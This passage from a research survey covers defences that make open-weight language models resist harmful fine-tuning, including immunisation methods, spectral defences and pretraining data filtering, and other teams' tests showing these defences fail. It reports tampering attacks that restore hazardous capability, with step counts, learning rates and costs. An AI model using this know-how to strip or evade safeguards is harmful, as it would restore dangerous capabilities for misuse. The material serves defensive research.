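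There are good reasons for this view, especially for language models. The two fields share a basic loss function and use similar techniques. RMU moves a model's activations on hazardous text much as NTL separates the features of two domains. RMU's evaluation tested whether accuracy on dangerous questions fell to the level of guessing, which is also the goal in NTL. There was no model trained without the hazardous text to compare it with. A researcher could relabel that experiment as NTL with very few changes, using Wikipedia as the source domain and hazardous papers as the target domain.

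Deletion and non-transfer differ in whether a model can do too badly on the restricted data. In deletion it can, because the model should match the accuracy of the retrained reference. In NTL, lower accuracy is better until it reaches guessing, as long as accuracy on the source domain doesn't suffer. A difference in use can't explain the digit networks, because even when the data and purpose are identical, the ordinary network passes the deletion test and fails the NTL test, while the NTL network does the opposite.

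The survey's division of roles also describes the goals of NTL better than its demonstrated results, since few NTL methods were published with tests of fine-tuning on the target domain. Immunisation aims to make a model resist fine-tuning, and a model can have a strong NTL barrier without that resistance.

Hong and colleagues are therefore largely right about the methods, which researchers do borrow from one field for the other. Borrowing the tests is riskier, because a deletion method would get a better NTL score for overshooting, and a working NTL barrier would fail a deletion test, where it would count as a trace of the target data.

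## Making a model hard to fine-tune towards a forbidden task

Immunisation has to control how well a model performs after somebody else has trained it further, which ordinary training never measures. The first methods did this by simulating that further training during immunisation.

### Simulating the adversary

Henderson and colleagues call a model self-destructing if it is useful for its intended tasks but gives an adversary no head start on a harmful one. They measure the head start as

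> benefit = (best performance from the released model with n examples) − (best performance from random weights with n examples)

where "best" covers every fine-tuning procedure the adversary can afford to try. If data are plentiful, the benefit is instead the computation saved in reaching a given performance. The model blocks the task if the benefit is zero or negative.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task and measures the copy's error after each step. It then changes the original weights to raise those errors while lowering the error on the intended task. MLAC also tunes the simulated adversary's learning rate and final layer to make the adversary stronger. When the harmful task has only two labels, raising the error could teach the model to swap them, which an adversary could easily reverse. MLAC therefore applies the best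 linear correction to the copy's outputs before measuring its error.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The intended task was to recognise a person's profession, and the forbidden task was to guess their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise a model with random weights could learn the forbidden task from ten examples, leaving little to block. The test adversary tried 50 combinations of settings and up to 1,000 training steps. It did about as well starting from the MLAC model as from random weights, whatever the amount of data. Sixteen simulated steps were enough for this result, while a version with none had no apparent effect.

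Deng and colleagues applied the idea to larger image networks. Their method, SOPHON, minimises

> L = −(average error on the forbidden domain after fine-tuning) + μ × (average error on the original domain)

where μ sets the balance. No formula gives the error after fine-tuning, so SOPHON estimates it:

1. Copy the model and choose fine-tuning settings at random, including the learning rate and whether the last layer starts afresh.
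2. Fine-tune the copy for 50 steps on images from the forbidden domain. After each step, measure how well it classifies other images from that domain.
3. Combine the 50 measurements into one penalty, and change the original model's weights to reduce it.
4. Train the original model for one step on its own domain to repair any damage.
5. Repeat the whole cycle 800 times.

An exact version of step 3 would calculate how changing the original weights alters all 50 fine-tuning steps. SOPHON ignores this dependence, which saves a lot of computation but makes the method less accurate.

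Maximising the copy's error made training unstable, for the same reason that gradient ascent is unstable. SOPHON instead minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the copy gives to the correct label. The gradient with respect to that label's score then equals p, so it shrinks as p falls and training can settle. A developer could use this penalty to block a face-recognition network from learning to classify people by race without blocking other uses of the same photographs. A second version of the penalty trains the copy to give every label the same probability. It needs no labels, but it blocks every classification task on those images.

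In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues pretrained a network on ten easy ImageNet classes and made CIFAR-10 the forbidden domain. They then fine-tuned the whole network for 20 passes over CIFAR-10 data that SOPHON had not used:

| Starting point | Accuracy on the original domain | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 62.7% |
| Ordinary pretrained network | 99.6% | 84.8% |
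| NTL network | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON network | 96.2% | 15.2% |

NTL gave almost no protection here, while the SOPHON network did far worse than a network trained from scratch. But this result depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With two other standard optimisers, Adam and Adadelta, the SOPHON network's accuracy was still rising after 20 passes. After 30 more, it reached 75.6% and 78.8%, 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch, though it took about ten times as long. SOPHON's simulation also used Adam, so the choice of optimiser can't be the whole explanation. The simulation lasted only 50 steps, and the protection probably didn't last through the longer runs of about 12,500. In NTLBench, retraining on labelled images also overcame SOPHON's protection.

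CIFAR-10 is also an easy case for using training from scratch as the baseline. Other networks trained from scratch on the full dataset exceed 90% accuracy, so an adversary with enough images wouldn't need the pretrained network. Immunisation matters most for tasks that are out of reach without pretraining, and the from-scratch baseline is hard to measure for those tasks.

In *Non-transferable Pruning*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) adjust the network's weights and also set to zero those that matter only for the forbidden domain. They pull that domain's classes together in the network's features, because fine-tuning can easily correct a network that separates the classes well but mislabels them. They then compare the pruned network with a randomly initialized one on increasing amounts of forbidden data and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. The area averaged −0.54, so overall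 the pruned networks were a worse starting point than random weights, though they could still have helped at some dataset sizes.

### Versions for language models

Two defences published in 2024 have become standard baselines for language models. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates tampering during training. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes it as an improved version of MLAC for large models. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, leaving less information for fine-tuning to build on.

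With either defence, an adversary who keeps training may still end up with a model that is both harmful and capable. Wang and colleagues try to prevent that combination. Their method, SEAM, links harmful learning to the loss of general ability, so that a model fine-tuned on harmful answers collapses. Let g_h be the gradient of the error on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on ordinary harmless text. SEAM minimises

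> L = −(error on harmful answers) + α × (error on refusals) + β × cos(g_h, g_b)

where α and β are weights, and the first term uses a logarithm to keep it from dominating. The last term makes the two gradients point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step of size η that reduces the harmful error then changes the error on harmless text by approximately

> −η × ‖g_h‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cos(g_h, g_b)

If both gradients have length 1, the cosine is −0.5, and η is 0.01, then each step raises the error on harmless text by 0.005. The first term in the loss makes the adversary need more steps, so more of this damage accumulates. Training on the cosine would normally require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for billions of weights. SEAM estimates their effect by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

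On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. Wang and colleagues then built the defence from seven categories of harmful content and fine-tuned the model on seven others. Harmfulness is the average score that a trained classifier gives the model's answers:

| Learning rate relative to the lowest | Unprotected model, harmfulness | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, general tests |
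|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 2.5 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 4 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Harder training makes the resulting model less useful. In a separate experiment without the cosine term, the model kept most of its general ability after harmful fine-tuning, so that term causes the collapse in general ability.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main comparison met this definition, but the result in the first row of the table narrowly meets it. The collapse also depends on what the training data contain. When a fifth of an otherwise harmless dataset was harmful, the protected model kept its general ability, scoring 50.8%, and its harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected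 model.

Collapse is a limited deterrent because an adversary who ruins one copy of the model can start again from the original download. Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against a few adversaries who adapted to the defence, but left open how well it would resist other adversaries who train for a particular harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

### Curvature and the speed of learning

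In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues consider three ways immunisation could slow down fine-tuning. The first is to trap the model at a local minimum where the loss on the harmful task is still high, which is how Deng and colleagues describe SOPHON's aim. Such points are rare in deep networks and hard to find. The second is to move the weights far from any good solution to the harmful task, but a pretrained model already starts close to good solutions for many tasks. The third is to change the loss's curvature.

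Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, built a theory of immunisation on curvature. Suppose the loss curves upwards in every direction, with a greatest curvature of σ_max and a least curvature of σ_min. The condition number is

> κ = σ_max / σ_min

A large κ describes a long, narrow valley. The steep sides limit the size of each step, because a larger step would overshoot, and small steps make slow progress along the valley floor. If w* is the lowest point and w_t the weights after t steps of gradient descent, a classical result says that

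> ‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × ‖w₀ − w*‖²

Here the error is the squared distance from the best weights. To guarantee a tenfold reduction, t must be large enough that (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ is at most 0.1. That takes about 22 steps when κ = 10 and about 2,300 when κ = 1,000. Reducing the distance itself tenfold would take twice as many steps.

Zheng and colleagues study an adversary who leaves a model's feature extractor unchanged and trains a new linear layer on top. They call the extractor immunised if it meets three conditions:

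- κ for the harmful task is much larger than it would be if the adversary trained on the raw inputs.
- κ for the original task is no larger than it would be on the raw inputs.
- The model still performs well on the original task.

For a linear extractor θ and squared error, the curvature is described by the matrix

> H = θᵀKθ

where K records how the data's features vary together. This shows when immunisation is impossible. Suppose two features vary equally and independently in both the harmful and the harmless data, so that κ is 1 for both tasks. Shrinking the second feature tenfold raises κ to 100 for the harmful task, but it does the same for the harmless one. To slow only the harmful task, the two datasets have to vary in different directions. This is a worrying condition for dangerous knowledge, which may differ little from the ordinary science around it.

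The training method adds two penalties to the error on the original task. One falls as the harmful task's condition number κ rises, and the other falls as the original task's κ drops. Zheng and colleagues prove that small enough gradient steps on each penalty move the corresponding κ in the intended direction. They also report good results on deep image networks, although the proofs don't apply to them.

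### Why a slow bound does not force slow learning

The classical result gives an upper limit on the remaining error, and the real error can fall much faster. For example, the loss 500x² + ½y² has curvature 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so its condition number κ is 1,000. With a step size of 1/1,000, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step from x = 1, y = 0, but takes about 1,150 steps from x = 0, y = 1 to cut the squared distance to the minimum tenfold. The first case is faster, despite having the same κ, because the starting point differs from the minimum only along the steep direction.

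Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, make this objection and look for a lower limit on the error. For ordinary learning rates, they prove a result of the form

> excess error after t steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ × (initial excess error) − G

where G grows with the learning rate and with the squared gradients met along the way. With κ = 1,000 and G close to zero, at least 74% of the excess error must remain after 100 steps. If the gradients are large, the right-hand side can be negative, and the result guarantees nothing. A defender therefore needs a large κ and a flat harmful loss.

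These two requirements are connected. In the same setting, the gradient g must satisfy

> ½‖g‖² ≥ σ_min × (excess error)

If the excess error and σ_min are both 1, the gradient can't be shorter than about 1.4. If σ_min is 0.001, the gradient can be as short as 0.045. The loss can be flat while the error is still high only if some direction has very little curvature. This analysis assumes a bowl-shaped loss and training on the whole dataset at every step, so it can guide the design of a method for language models but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

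Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, adds two parts to ordinary training on refusals. The first takes a short trial step in the direction that most reduces the harmful error, and penalises the reduction. For a step of length ρ, the reduction is about ρ‖g‖, so the penalty flattens the loss around the released weights. This part resembles the use of sharpness-aware minimisation in unlearning. The second part raises κ with little computation. It splits a batch of harmful examples into groups, computes each group's gradient, and trains the model to make the longest gradient longer and the shortest one shorter. These lengths are proxies for the greatest and least curvature.

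An experiment that added the parts separately supports the objection to relying on κ alone. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest maths problems, and measured how often the model then gave harmful answers:

| Training before fine-tuning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Refusals only | 23.9% |
| With a larger condition number | 20.1% |
| With a flatter harmful loss | 10.4% |
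| With both (BECON) | 3.7% |

BECON also made unlearning by negative preference optimisation more resistant to relearning. Training Zephyr-7B on 60 texts from the forget set raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 26% to 63% without BECON, but to only 36% with it.

The protection was much less durable when all the fine-tuning data were harmful, as they could be for an open-weight model. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after increasing numbers of passes over the data:

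| Defence | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

BECON was best at first, RepNoise did better at 20 and 50 passes, and by 100 passes the three were nearly equal. Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. BECON also reduced accuracy on tests of general ability, from 76.3% to 71.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but by only half a point on MMLU.

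### A limit on spectral defences

Spectral defences control the speed of learning through the singular values of a model's weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. SpecDef, designed by Rosati and colleagues, can raise the curvature as far as the defender likes. It enlarges some singular values and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning then takes steps that are far too large for the new curvature. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, every standard relearning run broke down at all the learning rates tested when the defence was strong enough, while scores on general tests changed by at most one percentage point.

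Rosati and colleagues also prove that this protection fails against a knowledgeable adversary, who can restore fast training by making the model larger. The increase needed grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength, so a defence a thousand times stronger is far less than a thousand times harder to undo. They also show that, under standard assumptions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit, so their result applies to a broad class of defences, not just to SpecDef. They recommend such methods against accidental misuse but see only limited value against a determined adversary.

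The proof doesn't clearly cover methods that also flatten the harmful gradient, such as BECON. But BECON's results under long training give little reason to expect that flattening avoids the problem.

### Tests by other teams

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues studied the durability of safeguards for open-weight models, and later papers cite their work as evidence that defences fail under stronger or more systematic tests. According to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in other teams' tests was several hundred.

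Varying the learning rate accounts for some of that gap. Rosati and colleagues retrained protected versions of Llama 3.1 on hazardous biology at five learning rates. TAR's protection looked strong only at the lowest rate, where accuracy on WMDP was still 31% after 510 steps. At the other four, accuracy passed 60% within 66 to 126 steps. The unprotected model took 10 to 30 steps at those rates, so TAR made relearning several times slower. RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to develop, slowed it very little, to 30 to 40 steps.

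The broadest test so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which subjected 21 open-weight language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to nine kinds of tampering. It searched through 40 settings for each pair of model and method, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A setting counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without this rule, the search could pick a model that agrees to everything but can no longer give useful answers. When the search ignored the rule, one model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

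The worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for every model. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, more than any of the other defences. But before any tampering, the model with TAR scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families.

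Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of tests while keeping the model useful. One of the seven, SDD, is meant to make a model's answers worse as harmful fine-tuning proceeds, as SEAM is. On two of the models, SDD's average score under malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. They tested neither SEAM nor RepNoise. TamperBench measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so its results don't show whether a model that lacks dangerous knowledge would be as easy to tamper with.

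Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that immunisation often loses much of its effect unless the simulated fine-tuning closely matches the real fine-tuning.

Immunisation looks more useful when the person fine-tuning the model doesn't control how much training is allowed. When Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 steps, with 2% of the data harmful, a defence called Booster, which they had tuned for this case, lowered one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuned defence made little difference under full-strength fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can cap the number of steps and screen the data, which a developer cannot do after releasing a model's weights. For such a company, a defence that only slows harmful learning may be enough.

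## Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

A developer can build the reference model for concept removal directly by filtering every example of the concept out of the data before pretraining. Researchers who test RMU and similar methods usually do without it because it has to be pretrained from scratch. The filtered model has no suppressed knowledge that a little fine-tuning could uncover, so an adversary has to teach it the subject.

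The match depends on how accurate the filter is. If it misses some documents, the model can still learn the subject from them, just as Goel and colleagues' networks learned from poisoned examples that hadn't been found. A filter also removes some harmless documents by mistake, so the model doesn't learn things the reference would have learned from them.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text on the dual-use biology that WMDP covers. Their filter has two stages:

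1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. Over 90% of documents pass at this point.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

The blocklist search clears most documents, so the classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught. This was about 8% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a final phase of 50 billion tokens. A milder version used the classifier only in the final phase and removed 5% of documents in that phase.

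Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that doesn't show the options and instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated abilities.

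The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-topic papers, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it gave the filtered models no knowledge of the hazardous topic.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts. This weakness matters most for models with search tools, although a person who can find the right paper can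 also read it without the model's help.

Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. Earlier teams filtered out toxic text, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to produce an insult, whereas a laboratory technique appears in few documents and is hard to reconstruct without them.

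They concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" for someone who can already run 100. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one fine-tuning run of that length would take close to 10 hours on a single H200 chip and cost about $50. The adversary would also need suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

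### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or discard each text whole, even an article on greenhouse farming that mentions salmonella only once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and training ignored the model's errors on them. A stricter version also replaced those tokens with a blank marker so that the model never saw them.

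With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size under both methods. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but not on other subjects.

Strict filtering also made the model easier to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The strictly filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not refuse other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

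Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text can compensate if the model is large enough, but it also removes more useful text.

### Reserving part of the network

Another approach keeps the unwanted documents in training but controls which weights learn from them. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024), and Schoepf and colleagues' method for corrupted images, which sends them through new neurons, applies the same idea after training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version for language models called selective gradient masking (SGTM):

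1. Before training, reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted topic. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 other units.
2. On documents labelled as belonging to the topic, run the whole network but update only the reserved weights.
3. On some of the documents labelled as unrelated, set the reserved weights to zero for that step, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
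4. On all other documents, train normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

If a filter misses a document, the whole network can learn from it. Under SGTM, a missed document goes through normal training in step 4, but by then the reserved weights have begun to specialise in its topic. They respond strongly to the document and absorb much of its content, and step 5 removes them. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text on the topic produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than other text. But the remaining weights changed by similar amounts for both kinds of text, so the size of the changes can't be the whole explanation.

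They measured how much leaks into the rest of the network by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled and went through normal training. The final model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7% (0.965/144). With filtering it would be 100%, because the model learns in full from every document the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

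In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but less than the weak one. It needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

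They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or SGTM. Part of SGTM's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly weaker general knowledge, since in the later stages of fine-tuning it relearned no more slowly than a weakly filtered model whose training had stopped early. SGTM therefore improves on filtering mainly when data is mislabeled.

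### Suppressing the topic during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the pretraining data and used some of the rejected documents as negative examples. Like Rathi and Radford, they chose medicine as the topic. They removed the 20% of training text that a classifier ranked as most medical, and set aside the top 5% for suppression. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps on the filtered text, they took one step of gradient ascent on the suppression set, with a learning rate three to five times the ordinary one.

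Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps keep rebuilding the model's general abilities. The two kinds of step need separate running averages of past gradients, which the optimiser uses to set the size and direction of each change. When Glarou and Jaggi let them share these averages in a small model, the loss on non-medical biology rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when the averages were separate. Suppression increases computation by about 2% and memory use by a third to a half.

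The test was how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, a model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The first three columns show how far each model's loss was above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning:

| Training | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to match the unfiltered model |
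|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER withstood fine-tuning for 20 times as long as document filtering and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than RMU or token filtering. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters. The protection was still small. At 40,960 tokens per fine-tuning step, document filtering lasted two or three steps and DETER about 51.

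### Why filtering looks durable in one experiment and fragile in another

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many as the 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's test. The experiments measured different things:

| Removed topic | Parameters | What had to recover | Tokens after filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology | 6.9 billion | Answers to test questions | Up to 305 million |
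| Biology on Wikipedia | 254 million | Prediction of biology articles | 85–92 million |
| Medicine | 1.03 billion | Prediction of medical papers | 0.10 million |

A model can get better at predicting medical papers without getting better at answering medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi checked this on models with up to 521 million parameters. At that size, the document-filtered model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text after 120,000 tokens of fine-tuning. Its loss on medical questions, however, was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, up from 1.37 before fine-tuning, so it would have recovered nothing by O'Brien and colleagues' measure.

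Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned from educational web pages and had no extra training on PubMed. A filtered model can therefore match it quickly by picking up the style and vocabulary of research papers, especially as filtering had raised its loss on those papers by only 0.21. The unfiltered model in the Wikipedia experiment was much harder to match because it had trained on well over 100 million tokens of the kind of text used in the test.

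Medical terms and facts appear throughout ordinary writing, so a model trained on filtered data still learns much of what it needs to predict a medical paper. WMDP's questions, by contrast, concern specialised facts that appear in few documents.

Model size probably explains less. The Wikipedia model was a quarter of the size of Glarou and Jaggi's largest, yet needed hundreds of times as many tokens. In their own experiments, models trained on filtered documents needed between 0.10 and 0.13 million tokens at every size. O'Brien and colleagues' models also trained on about 27 times as much text, and no experiment has isolated the effect of that.

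The attacks also differed in strength. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that undid each defence fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate, so a better-tuned attack might have succeeded sooner in their tests.

Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons of token counts from different experiments, but even DETER's factor of 20 applies only to predicting the text of papers. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to 16 million tokens, DETER's largest model was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered model.

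Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering also removed ability from protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, but that restoring it was cheap. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. Larger models lost more ability and cost more to repair, but restoring the largest, with 3 billion parameters, still took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost at most $79. The missing sequences are mostly public, so collecting data is a much weaker obstacle here than it may be for weapons-related text.

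### What developers disclose

Filtering is a common safeguard, and Maiwald and colleagues name Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among the released models trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining. They leave "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training. The report's account of filtering doesn't mention weapons-related knowledge, so the filtering probably wouldn't remove the knowledge that WMDP tests.

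Developers of biological models have disclosed which data they excluded from training. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. It is easier to define these exclusions than to define which ordinary text belongs to a topic, because databases already label each sequence by organism.

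*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-relevant content as a priority. A shared filter would spare smaller developers the work of building their own, and outsiders could test it.

### What filtering costs

The most direct drawback of filtering is that it also removes neighbouring knowledge. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The rest are harmless, but probably close to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues saw no drop in general scores, but they acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

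Filtering is also inflexible. If a developer learns after pretraining that another topic is dangerous, they have to pretrain the model again to filter it out. Giving different users models with different knowledge requires a separate pretraining run for each version.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends gradient routing to address the second problem. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to each layer for every sensitive topic, and text on that topic mainly trains its module. The topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One training run gave results close to those of five separately filtered models. The four modules can be switched on or off in any combination, which gives 16 versions of the model.

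GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. When half the training data was unlabelled, a GRAM model with its modules off predicted the removed topics about as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. A filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model at 85%. GRAM closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the relearning test used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues don't know how later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, would affect the separation, and they expect some developers to avoid the extra complexity. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing to reinforcement learning at 8 billion parameters and fine-tuning at 32 billion, but to remove unwanted behaviour,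 not knowledge. Neither GRAM nor SGTM helps with a topic that nobody thought of before training began.

People doing defensive work, such as designing a vaccine or protecting a computer network, may need the knowledge that the filter removed. A company that hosts its own model can offer a filtered version to the public and a full one to approved users. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, without starting again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still answer from documents it is given, by giving trusted users a database of sensitive papers. With GRAM, the company would switch on the relevant module for those users.

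None of these arrangements works once the weights are public, because the developer has to remove the module or the data before release and can't tell who downloads the model. Vaccine researchers would then have to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, just as an adversary would. Their model might also be less capable, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding knowledge after pretraining can be less effective than including it from the start.
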